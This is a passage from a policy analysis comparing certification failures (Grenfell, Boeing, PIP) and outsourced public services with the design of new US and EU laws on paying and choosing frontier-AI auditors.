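The June 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. It spread rapidly through cladding installed during a recent refurbishment, which the local council's own building control department had approved. Grenfell is therefore not a simple case of private inspectors failing where public ones would have succeeded.

Since the 1980s, developers in England had been able to hire a private "approved inspector" for building control instead of using the council. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in 2024, found that these inspectors' interest in winning and keeping customers conflicted with their duty to protect the public. Councils competed for the same work, which gave their staff a similar conflict. The inquiry held that the local council's building control department bore considerable responsibility for the tower's dangerous condition because it had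 failed to check the refurbishment properly.

Private organisations had also certified the building products. The British Board of Agrément issued a certificate for the cladding panels, and designers and inspectors across the industry relied on its certificates. The law did not require these certificates, but official guidance accepted them as evidence. Arconic, the manufacturer, had concealed test results that showed how dangerous the panels could be. The inquiry also criticised the Board for being too willing to accommodate its customers. It criticised the national body that accredited certifiers for not examining those certifiers rigorously enough.

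The Building Safety Act 2022 ended developers' choice of inspector for residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. A public Building Safety Regulator now decides whether to approve these buildings and charges developers for its work. As in Gujarat's reformed audits, the party being checked pays but can't choose who checks it. By 2025, the regulator's approvals often took more than twice the 12 weeks they should have taken. For most other buildings, developers can still choose a private inspector. The inquiry recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should perform building control.

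### How much can disasters show?

The Boeing, PIP and Grenfell cases are well known because they went badly wrong. Investigating them can show how a certifier failed, but not how often certifiers fail or whether public inspectors would have done better. Stein and colleagues partly avoided this problem by selecting audit regimes from critical industries with rapid innovation, whether or not those industries had suffered a disaster, but they did not measure how well each regime worked.

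Aviation's overall record is much better than the 737 MAX suggests. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a major US passenger airline or its regional partners killed more than one person, although most of their aircraft had gone through delegated certification. After the congressional report, the FAA said its processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Pilots, maintenance crews and air traffic controllers also deserve much of the credit, but the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that delegation usually produces dangerous aircraft.

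Medical devices provide some evidence of a trade-off between speed and safety. Europe's notified bodies often approved new devices earlier than the US Food and Drug Administration, a public agency that decides on high-risk devices itself. Hwang and colleagues reported in the BMJ in 2016 that safety alerts or recalls later affected 27 per cent of devices approved first in Europe and 14 per cent of those approved first in the US. Manufacturers may have taken their riskier devices to Europe first, and the two systems also required different evidence. These figures do not measure how patients benefited from earlier access.

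### What the cases have in common

Payment by the applicant can't explain the disasters by itself, since applicants also paid in ordinary years, as did thousands of accredited hospitals. In all three disasters, a company also withheld important information. Boeing did not tell the FAA about its simulator test, PIP hid its silicone and Arconic concealed its test results. Even an honest, independently funded certifier can miss withheld information if it depends on what the applicant chooses to show it. Unannounced visits, access to business records and protected contact with employees address this weakness more directly than changing who pays would.

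Governments mostly responded by supervising certifiers more closely, without changing how they were paid. England went furthest by no longer letting applicants choose their certifier, though only for tall buildings. Both England and the EU then ran short of people to do the work, which caused delays. Frontier AI already has too few qualified evaluators, so a government that suddenly raised its standards for them could face the same delays unless it paid for training first.

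Boeing's representatives knew a great deal but depended on Boeing for their careers, while TÜV Rheinland was a separate company that saw little of what PIP did between visits. Embedded AI evaluators could have inside knowledge and an outside employer, which would improve on both arrangements. But they would repeat the failure at Boeing if their contracts stopped them from telling a regulator about a danger they found.

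## What happens when governments pay private providers to deliver public services?

Applicants pay the notified bodies and hospital accreditors that assess them. If governments paid instead, these assessors would have less reason to please applicants, but they could still make more money by doing the work cheaply. Governments have long bought ambulance services, prison places and schooling from private providers, and researchers have measured the results. Outcomes vary widely, partly because contracts can specify some kinds of quality much better than others.

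### Why a contractor may cut too much

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything. A prison contract can specify the number of meals, but it can't describe every situation in which a guard may use force. The contractor usually decides what the contract leaves open, whereas the government makes those decisions when it runs the service itself.

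Suppose a city needs an ambulance service, and the person who runs it has two ideas. One is to hire cheaper, less experienced crews, and the other is to train crews better. The contract rules out neither. These figures are invented:

| | Cheaper crews | Better training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the manager's own effort | €40,000 | €20,000 |
| Saving on running costs | €100,000 | None |
| Effect on patients | €100,000 of harm | €50,000 of benefit, after costs |
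| Net value to society | −€40,000 | +€30,000 |
| Gain to a private contractor | +€60,000 | +€5,000 |
| Gain to a public manager | −€40,000 | −€7,500 |

The contractor keeps all the savings from cheaper crews and bears none of the harm. Better training earns the contractor money only if the city agrees to a higher price. If the two split the benefit of training equally, the contractor receives €25,000 for €20,000 of effort, so both ideas are worth pursuing for the contractor.

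A public manager needs the city's approval for either idea and ends up pursuing neither. Cheaper crews would do as much harm to patients as they saved in money, so there is no gain to share. The city would welcome better training, but it could replace the manager and still keep half the benefit. The manager can therefore bargain only over the other half and would get €12,500, which isn't enough to justify the effort.

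The contractor's two changes leave society €10,000 worse off than the public service would. But if cheaper crews did only €50,000 of harm, society would be €40,000 better off with the contractor. It would also be better off, by €30,000, if the contract could specify how experienced the crews must be.

In the full model, the manager can choose any amount of effort. Effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c(e)* and does harm worth *b(e)*, while effort *i* on improving quality brings a net benefit of *β(i)*. A prime (′) marks the effect of one more unit of effort, which costs 1. The share of an idea's value that the government would lose by replacing a public manager is *λ*, which was one half in the example. Each party keeps adding effort until these conditions hold:

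| | Cutting costs | Improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2) × [c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2) × β′(i) = 1 |

The contractor's condition omits the harm *b*, so the contractor cuts costs too far. The contractor also does too little to improve quality, but a public manager does even less unless he or she is irreplaceable (*λ* = 1). In the model, a contracted service is therefore always cheaper than a public one, but its quality may be better or worse.

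Hart and colleagues conclude that governments should contract out rubbish collection, where cutting costs does little damage. They also favour private weapons makers, because new ideas matter a great deal and a contract can specify how a weapon must perform. They think the case for public provision is reasonably strong for prisons and very strong for the police. Competition can strengthen the case for contracting out if users can judge quality, because a contractor that lets quality slip will lose customers.

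This reasoning assumes that officials act in the public interest. Corrupt officials may outsource too much, because a contractor will pay a bribe for a profitable contract. In Mississippi, the head of the prison service and a senior colleague received long prison sentences for taking bribes to promote private contracting. Officials who want to reward public-sector unions may instead outsource too little.

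### Ambulances and hospitals

Stockholm's ambulance service provides a nearly direct test of the theory. In *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022) studied more than a million call-outs between 2009 and 2016. Both public and private crews answered calls, and patients couldn't choose between them. Dispatchers normally sent the nearest available ambulance, whoever ran it.

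Private ambulances mostly served the suburbs, where patients were younger. Knutsson and Tyrefors therefore compared people who had called from the same small area, about 190 by 140 metres. Within such an area, whether a private or a public ambulance came depended mainly on which was free nearby. The patients served by each kind were almost identical on 36 characteristics, such as age and earlier illnesses.

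| Outcome | Private ambulances compared with public ones |
|---|---|
| Cost per hour of service | About 20 per cent lower |
| Time to set off | 8 seconds shorter |
| Time to reach the patient | 61 seconds shorter |
| Patients left at home | 3.2 percentage points more |
| Deaths within one day | 0.1 percentage points more |
| Deaths within three years | 0.42 percentage points more |

The region could fine an operator for setting off late and monitored how long ambulances took to reach patients, but no fine depended on patients' health. The private companies did better on the parts of the service that the region measured and worse on the rest.

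About 31 per cent of patients died within three years, so the relative increase in the risk of death was small, at 1.4 per cent. But private ambulances served about 100,000 patients a year, which implies about 420 additional deaths among each year's patients. Outsourcing saved up to €6.2 million a year, while the lost years of healthy life were worth €10 million on Knutsson and Tyrefors's most cautious assumptions.

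The companies received an essentially fixed annual fee, so leaving a patient at home earned them nothing extra. They seem to have saved money on staff instead. Their employees worked at least 17 per cent more hours than public employees, for at least 7 per cent less per hour. About 21 per cent left each year, compared with 13 per cent at the public provider. The contract required a specialist nurse in every emergency ambulance but could not ensure that the nurse was rested or good at diagnosis. Private crews identified fewer heart and circulatory problems, although they were just as likely to recognise a cardiac arrest, which is hard to miss.

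The study compares one public provider with no more than three companies, so some of the difference may come from how these particular organisations were run. The evidence on staff is less certain than the evidence on deaths because it comes partly from news reports and unions.

Research on England's National Health Service (NHS) covers far more providers but can't establish cause as convincingly. *Outsourcing health-care services to the private sector and treatable mortality rates* (Goodair and Reeves, 2022) examined £204 billion of spending by 173 regional NHS buyers between 2013 and 2020. When the share going to for-profit companies rose by one percentage point, deaths from treatable causes in the area were 0.38 per cent higher the following year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.55). The growth in outsourcing since 2014 was associated with an estimated 557 additional deaths (confidence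 interval 153 to 961).

Outsourcing had no significant link with deaths preventable by public health measures rather than medical treatment, so a general decline in local health is a less likely explanation. But regions that outsourced more may have differed in other ways, and Goodair and Reeves warn against assuming that outsourcing caused the deaths. Their spending data don't show which services the companies provided, and the death rates include people whom the companies never treated. A follow-up, *Two sides of the same coin*, found that the link appeared to be separate from cuts in public funding, which makes those cuts a less likely explanation.

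*Value-based care as a solution to resolve the open debate* objects that the English data don't show how complex patients' conditions were. It cites a Spanish study in which heart-bypass patients were less likely to die in outsourced hospitals than in publicly managed ones, after adjustment for patient risk. *Impact on healthcare and operational outcomes of outsourcing* (2025), a study of hospitals in Madrid, calls the evidence comparing public and private management limited and inconsistent.

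Planned operations may be easier to outsource than emergency care. *Determinants of quality in the independent and public hospital sectors in England* (2025) reports that New Zealand treated more patients and shortened waiting times in public hospitals by contracting out planned operations. In Norway, private firms carried out day surgery more cheaply than public hospitals, perhaps partly because the firms treated less severe cases.

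### Paying for beds and enrolments

A provider can also respond too strongly to what the contract does measure. Mississippi paid private prisons a fixed amount per day for each occupied bed, so they lost money whenever an inmate's release left a bed empty. *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (Mukherjee, 2021) found that inmates in private prisons served about 90 extra days, which offset half of the state's savings from the lower daily price.

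Inmates in private prisons had longer sentences to begin with, so simply comparing them with inmates in public prisons would have been misleading. But the state filled new beds in private prisons almost as soon as they opened, so an inmate's chance of going to one depended partly on timing. Mukherjee used the opening, expansion and closure of prisons between 1996 and 2004 to separate the effect of private prisons from differences between inmates.

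A parole board of state employees decided when to release inmates, but it considered their behaviour in prison. Private prisons cited 46 per cent of their inmates for misconduct, compared with 18 per cent in public prisons. After accounting for differences between inmates, Mukherjee found that those in private prisons were still 9 to 14 per cent more likely to receive a citation.

The citations may reflect lower pay rather than a deliberate effort to keep beds full. Private guards earned about $35,000 a year and public guards $50,000, and the lower-paid guards may have had more trouble keeping order. The study found no clear effect on reoffending, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

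A French experiment shows how a contractor can meet its targets by helping many people a little. The experiment covered 44,000 job seekers in about 216 public employment offices, according to J-PAL's *Accompagnement des demandeurs d'emploi*. Some could receive intensive counselling from public caseworkers and others from private firms. The firms received part of their fee when someone enrolled and the rest on delivery (Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand, 2013, *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job-Seekers*).

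In the version of their study published in 2014, Behaghel and colleagues found that the public and private programmes had statistically similar effects among everyone assigned to them, whether or not they enrolled. But the private firms enrolled more people, so the public programme was twice as effective per participant.

An earlier version of the study found no sign that the firms had picked the easiest clients. The firms seemed to enrol as many people as possible and then make a minimal effort for some. The published study found suggestive evidence that they did least for the clients with the best chance of a job. This could have been profitable, because these clients may earn the firm its second payment without much help. The firms may also have been less skilled at counselling, so their incentives may not explain the whole difference.

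Australia has outsourced its employment services for decades. *Privatized employment services in Australia* (2026) describes "creaming", in which providers profit from clients who need little help, and "parking", in which they neglect those who need the most. The paper also notes that public caseworkers with too many clients commonly do the same. Outsourcing can therefore strengthen a temptation that public employees already have.

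A government can write a clear contract and still fail to enforce it. In 1995 a riot broke out at a New Jersey detention centre that the company ESMOR ran for the US immigration service. ESMOR had won the contract with a low bid based on low wages. It hired former warehouse guards, which the contract allowed, but gave them less training than the contract required. The immigration service failed to enforce its terms even though its officials worked on the premises, and Hart and colleagues report that ESMOR told its guards not to share information with them.

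### Where outsourcing helped

Cambodia's government had more success with contracted health services. In 1999 it hired nongovernmental organisations to manage public health services in five districts that it had randomly selected as eligible. The contracts set targets for maternal and child health care. Bloom and colleagues reported in *Contracting for Health* (2006) that the targeted outcomes improved by about half a standard deviation compared with other districts, while outcomes without targets changed little.

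The Cambodian contractors don't seem to have neglected other work to meet their targets. They also reduced staff absences and kept more clinics open 24 hours a day. The programme increased public spending on health, so these gains can't all be due to better management.

Elderly care in Sweden is another favourable case, which is surprising because survival is hard to guarantee in a contract. Bergman, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *Privatization and Quality*, used the gradual opening of elderly care to private providers between 1990 and 2009 to study its effect on mortality. Knutsson and Tyrefors report that the published version found lower mortality in private nursing homes than in public ones. They suggest that patients' ability to choose a provider may explain why private nursing homes did better than private ambulances. Families can visit several nursing homes before choosing one,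 which isn't possible with ambulance crews in an emergency.

The evidence on schools is more divided. Charter schools in the United States receive public money but operate outside many of the rules for ordinary public schools. Popular ones in Boston admit pupils by lottery, so researchers can compare winners with losers. Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and colleagues did so in *Accountability and Flexibility in Public Schools* (2011) and found large gains, including more than 0.3 standard deviations in middle-school maths for each year at a charter school. These results apply only to schools popular enough to need a lottery.

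Louisiana's vouchers pay for disadvantaged pupils to attend private schools. In *Free to Choose* (2018), Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Walters used lotteries to show that attending a private school with a voucher lowered maths scores by 0.4 standard deviations. Hart and colleagues had expected vouchers to work well because schools would compete for pupils. But the private schools had often been losing pupils before they joined. The programme may have attracted weak schools that needed the money, and parents did not reliably avoid them.

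In 2016, Liberia's government handed the management of 93 randomly selected public schools to private operators. *Outsourcing Education* (Romero, Sandefur and Sandholtz, 2020) found that pupils scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in English and maths after one school year. An earlier version of the study found that teachers were also 50 per cent more likely to be at school.

The operators received an extra $50 per pupil, which doubled what the government spent in ordinary schools. Their results varied considerably, and Devex's *Early results did private outsourcing improve Liberia's schools* reported that learning declined slightly under one of the eight in the first year. Some operators behaved in harmful ways that the government had not foreseen. An early account of the trial explained that the largest operator's contract let it move surplus pupils and weaker teachers to other government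 schools. Test scores in the operator's own schools couldn't measure the effect on the schools that had to take these pupils and teachers.

### Which conditions mattered?

| Service | What payment or supervision depended on | How providers were chosen | Could they select clients? | Type of provider | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm ambulances | Speed and staffing | Auctions, mainly on price | No | For-profit | Faster and cheaper, but more deaths |
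| English health services | Varied by contract | Regional buyers | In some services | For-profit | Linked to more treatable deaths |
| Mississippi prisons | Occupied beds | Proposals at least 10 per cent cheaper than public prisons | No | For-profit | Longer stays; no clear effect on reoffending |
| French job counselling | Enrolment and delivery | Bids | Partly | Private firms | Half the effect per participant |
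| Cambodian health services | Health targets | Bids | No | Nonprofit | Better results on targets |
| Boston charter schools | Test scores, with a risk of closure | State approval and parents' choice | Not where lotteries decided | Nonprofit | Higher scores |
| Louisiana vouchers | Enrolment and test scores | Schools volunteered; parents chose | Not where lotteries decided | Mostly religious schools | Lower scores |
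| Liberian schools | Enrolment | Government selection | Partly | Companies and nonprofits | Higher scores, some harmful conduct |

The Stockholm and Cambodian cases suggest that contractors usually improve what the buyer measures. A 2019 review by Andersson, Jordahl and Josephson, cited by Knutsson and Tyrefors, likewise concludes that quality depends on how well a contract can specify it. But voucher pupils' test scores fell in Louisiana even though the state could easily measure them. A measure helps only if the provider knows how to improve the result and has a strong reason to do so.

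The buyer's reason for outsourcing also seems to matter. Stockholm and Mississippi wanted to save money, while Cambodia and Liberia spent more than before. The extra money may therefore partly explain the better results in Cambodia and Liberia, and public managers with the same budget might have achieved some of the same gains.

Providers that can choose their clients often look better than they are, which makes many simple comparisons of public and private services unreliable. Selection can't explain the deaths in Stockholm or the longer stays in Mississippi, because providers there couldn't choose their clients. Preventing selection makes a comparison fairer, but a contractor can still save money on staff.

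Nonprofits have a weaker reason to cut quality, because they can't distribute the savings to owners. Several studies found that for-profit nursing homes performed worse than private nonprofit ones, according to Knutsson and Tyrefors. But the table includes few nonprofits, and those in Cambodia and Boston also faced clear targets or possible closure. Supervision may have contributed more to their results than nonprofit status did.

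Better contracts might solve some of these problems. *Procure Better*, a project at IFN, the Swedish research institute where Knutsson and Tyrefors work, examines whether stricter requirements in Stockholm's later ambulance contracts improved private crews' performance. If they did, the deaths would seem to result more from poor purchasing than from private ownership.

### Buying evaluations of AI

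No study has tested whether a government gets better evaluations of AI by buying them or by employing its own evaluators. Governments already buy advice and some testing from private evaluators, but anyone predicting the quality of that work has to infer it from other services.

A contract can specify which models to test, which benchmarks to run and when to deliver the report. It is much harder to specify how much effort the evaluator should put into bringing out a dangerous ability, just as it is harder to specify how carefully a doctor should diagnose a patient than how quickly an ambulance should arrive. An evaluator could meet every term of the contract while assigning junior staff, using less computing time or giving up after a few methods fail.

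Private ambulance crews in Stockholm left more patients at home and missed more heart disease than public crews did. Similarly, a hurried AI evaluator would probably miss dangers more often than it would invent them. Researchers discovered the problem in Stockholm because Sweden records every death, but there would be no such record of a dangerous ability that evaluators missed unless someone later used it to cause harm.

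A government could measure some of this quality by, for example, hiding a known flaw in a copy of a model and checking whether the evaluator finds it. This would expose careless work, but only on the kinds of flaws that officials thought to hide. If the contract paid heavily for finding these flaws, evaluators would have a reason to neglect other dangers.

No simple way of paying evaluators avoids the problem. Payment per completed test would encourage many shallow tests, and payment for enrolment seems to have had a similar effect in France. Payment by the day would reward long investigations whether or not they were useful. A fixed annual fee would avoid both effects, but the evaluator would keep whatever it saved on staff, as Stockholm's ambulance companies did.

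Choosing the cheapest bidder would be particularly risky. Skilled people and computing time make up much of the cost of an evaluation, so a very low bidder would probably cut one or the other. The shortage of qualified evaluators would also weaken competition. Testing methods change quickly, so a government tied to one evaluator would have to renegotiate often, with little bargaining power. Hart and colleagues raise a similar objection to outsourcing foreign policy, where a government can't predict what it will need.

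Selection is easier to control because a government could assign models to evaluators, who might otherwise prefer cooperative developers or systems that are simple to test. It would have more trouble preventing an evaluator from choosing the easiest tests for an assigned model. Developers, unlike patients and prisoners, can also often limit what an evaluator sees, regardless of who pays.

Several leading evaluators are nonprofits, which is mildly reassuring given the evidence from nursing homes. But a nonprofit could still give the government a quick, superficial evaluation and spend the savings on research it cared about more.

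The strongest argument for buying evaluations is innovation. Private evaluators have developed many of the current methods, while public bodies face pay limits and may struggle to reward good ideas. In Hart and colleagues' theory, these conditions favour private providers if cutting costs does little harm or the contract can prevent that harm. This requirement is plausibly met for developing new tests or running standard benchmarks that others can repeat, but is much less likely to be met for a final judgement that a model is safe enough to release. A government could therefore buy the tests and leave that judgement to its own staff, which is close to what Stein and colleagues propose.

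Buying expert judgement creates a further risk if the expert also works for the companies that the government regulates. In *Outsourcing Policy-Related Functions in Australia*, Anaf, Freeman and Baum (2025) used documents and 11 interviews to study the Australian government's use of consultancies for policy work. They identified conflicts of interest and damage to the public service's own abilities, but accepted that governments sometimes have good reasons to hire consultants. The study is small and doesn't compare consultants' work with that of public employees.

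In the best-known Australian case, a partner at the consultancy PwC advised the government on new laws against tax avoidance and shared its confidential plans with colleagues, who used them to win business from multinational companies. An AI evaluator that worked for both a regulator and developers could be tempted to misuse the regulator's confidential information in the same way. The regulator could forbid the evaluator from working for developers in the contract, but it would still need staff who understood AI evaluation well enough to notice a breach.

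## What do the new audit laws require, and who pays under them?

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, but developers choose and pay their auditors. California will approve and register AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one, and Connecticut has authorised a small pilot. The European Union ordinarily lets developers choose their evaluators, but it can also send in experts that it chooses.

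| Rules | Is an audit compulsory? | Who selects and pays? | Who may do it? | Who supervises the auditor? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028, for large developers | The developer | Any competent firm without a financial interest in the developer | No body licenses or inspects auditors | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | No | The company, if it wants an audit | Organisations designated by the state | Government Operations Agency | The criteria for designation |
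| California AB 1405 | No | Clients hire auditors, who pay a yearly fee to register | Registered auditors only, from 2029 | The same agency, with the accountancy board for accountants | The register of auditors |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | Companies opt in | Up to five organisations approved by the state | Department of Consumer Protection | An evaluation of the pilot |
| EU Code of Practice | Expected of companies that sign, with exceptions | The developer | Qualified independent evaluators | The AI Office sees the developer's report but doesn't license evaluators | A summary, where needed |
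| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Yes, if the AI Office decides to evaluate a model | The AI Office | Independent experts | The AI Office | No duty to publish |

### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) explains that California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, and that Illinois added a yearly audit.

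The audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. From 2028, each company must also hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance.

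None of OpenAI's four embedded assessments covers this question, so the Illinois audits could fill an important gap. The auditor has to describe and explain any material departure from the requirements and assess the company's internal controls in detail. But the developer writes the framework. The act lists ten subjects the framework must address, such as the security of unreleased models, without setting a maximum level of risk, so a developer would pass by following even a weak framework. The auditor also doesn't have to test any models.

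Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This definition leaves out most of the harms people suffer from AI today, including the emotional dependence on chatbots that Brundage and colleagues wanted audits to cover. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of the new American laws and proposals in general. The audit also doesn't cover the duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in a separate section.

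An auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting frontier-model safety experts, but doesn't need a licence or the state's approval. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the results. The act doesn't define "financial interest". A shareholding would surely count, but a consultancy that earned money from the developer for other work might argue that it had none. The report must disclose the conflicts of interest of the people who did the audit, but this wouldn't necessarily reveal their firm's other contracts.

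The act allows developers to pay auditors but doesn't require it, so METR could in principle use its donors' money to do an Illinois audit, though the developer would still have to choose METR.

Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make them read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality. The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

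The state's attorney general and emergency management agency are also entitled only to a copy with the permitted redactions, even if they request the report. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during a lawsuit. Ordinarily, though, an Illinois auditor could know about a danger that the state doesn't, as Boeing's representatives did.

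The act protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with authority to investigate. It doesn't mention reports to the auditor. An employee who reported to an auditor would have to look to other laws for protection, and the dismissals at OpenAI give employees reason to worry about being unprotected.

The act is legally binding, unlike the voluntary White House Accord, but its penalties are small. A developer that skips its audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated, the first fine might cost no more than a moderately thorough audit. Bad publicity would probably matter more to a large company than the fine. The act sets no penalty for an auditor that does poor work.

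### The idea of a regulatory market

Illinois relies on developers to find a competent auditor. An older proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, would have governments decide which private firms are competent to regulate companies, and license them. Governments would set the results they want, and companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed firm of their choice. The firms would compete to find better or cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any firm that failed to deliver the required results.

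A government could, for example, set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would then work out which tests or software checks would keep accidents within that limit.

Supporters argue that governments can't write detailed rules fast enough for AI and lack the experts to do it. A private regulator can change its methods without waiting for a legislature and has a commercial reason to invent better ones. Elected governments would still decide how much risk to accept, whereas under self-regulation the companies decide that.

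American legislators have taken up a version of this idea called the "independent verification organisation" (IVO), a private body that a public authority licenses or designates to assess AI systems. The advocacy group Fathom promotes the model, and California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of California's bill. In a statement released by Fathom, Hadfield described a scheme that companies join voluntarily because verification benefits them. This is milder than the original proposal, which would have required companies to buy regulation.

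In a Fathom survey cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 67 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs, although many had probably never heard of them before the survey.

A regulatory market works best when the government can measure results. For example, the government could compare the accident rates of cars under different private regulators and notice if one was too lax. But a lax verifier of frontier models could have a perfect record for years because catastrophes are rare, and the first evidence of its failure might be a disaster. Officials would therefore have to judge verifiers by their methods, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to let them do without.

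### California and Connecticut

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must at least consider whether a candidate can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it is to consider include material misrepresentations in an audit report, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

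An IVO may accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. Officials may find a reasonable rate as hard to determine as Apollo's "fair market value".

No developer has to use an IVO, and the legal benefit of doing so is modest. If someone sues a company over harm its AI caused, an audit under a standard the agency identified is relevant but doesn't decide the case. The law doesn't require anyone to publish audit results. IVOs must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any funding changes that affect their independence, so officials could notice if one developer began to supply most of an IVO's income.

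California legislators narrowed the scheme before passing it. An Assembly analysis of an earlier draft describes two kinds of audit, one of compliance with state law and one against an "advanced safety standard". The final definition of a covered audit includes only checks of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more strictly. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the same agency, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A registered auditor can't audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. This rule is broader than the Illinois one and could well disqualify a consultancy that sells a developer other services. Members of the public can report misconduct,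 and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

The bill's limits on auditors taking jobs with the developers they audit became weaker as it progressed. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking such jobs for 12 months after completing an audit. The digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting one while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply soon after signing the report.

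Licensed accountants and accounting firms are exempt from some of the law's reporting and independence requirements if they meet certain conditions. If one of them breaks the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. The board has long experience disciplining auditors, but it would need outside help to judge whether an accountant had misunderstood a test of a frontier model.

Registration fees go into a fund for running the scheme. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover even the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but it would be a serious expense for a nonprofit with 20 staff. The state may have to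 subsidise the register if it wants small evaluators to join.

Connecticut's pilot is one section of a broader consumer-protection act, which the governor signed on 2 June 2026 (LegiScan, *CT HB05222*, 2026). The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations, and a university research institute must evaluate the pilot and make recommendations (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222*, 2026). The section replaced similar provisions in another bill, which would have created a four-year project in which companies could earn seals of approval, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*. Verified companies may also be able to use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

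The planned evaluation is a strength because none of the other state laws requires an outside study of whether private verification works. But companies that volunteer are probably more careful than average, so the pilot may provide little evidence of how verifiers would treat a reluctant client.

Two other states are at an earlier stage. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful there, and an Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would create a voluntary licence.

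### Proposals in Congress

Illinois requires audits and California licenses auditors, but neither state does both. Two federal proposals would. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess the largest developers every six months. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft released in June, also provides for audits twice a year, by IVOs that CAISI would license.

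Neither bill had become law by October 2026, when Kalkar and colleagues surveyed American legislation. Bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

The discussion draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a small evaluator might refuse the work, since a single claim after a catastrophe could bankrupt it. But the immunity would also cover negligence, so a claim like the one that succeeded against TÜV Rheinland in France would fail. An IVO would then risk less by doing a superficial audit, unless CAISI was willing to take away its licence.

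The draft would also override some state AI laws. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois legislators built on California's and New York's laws to create a state-led national standard. The Illinois act lets developers follow federal rules instead only if the federal audits are substantially equivalent or stricter. Congress could override that condition and replace the Illinois audit with a weaker one.

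### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models, meaning risks of large-scale harm across the EU. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined and has to show compliance by other means.

Companies that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The Code makes two exceptions:

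- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through a full risk assessment.
- The company can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 working days.

A company that relies on the exception for failed searches must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. It must also justify itself to the AI Office, which receives a report on the model. Companies may use this exception often because few qualified evaluators are available. A developer that offered very little testing time could fail to find a suitable evaluator who wanted the job, and the AI Office would have to determine whether the search had been genuine.

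The evaluators must be independent of the company, but the company appoints them, and the Code doesn't create a separate fund to pay them. The company's report to the AI Office must explain its choice of evaluators and include any available reports from them, subject to confidentiality. The company has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

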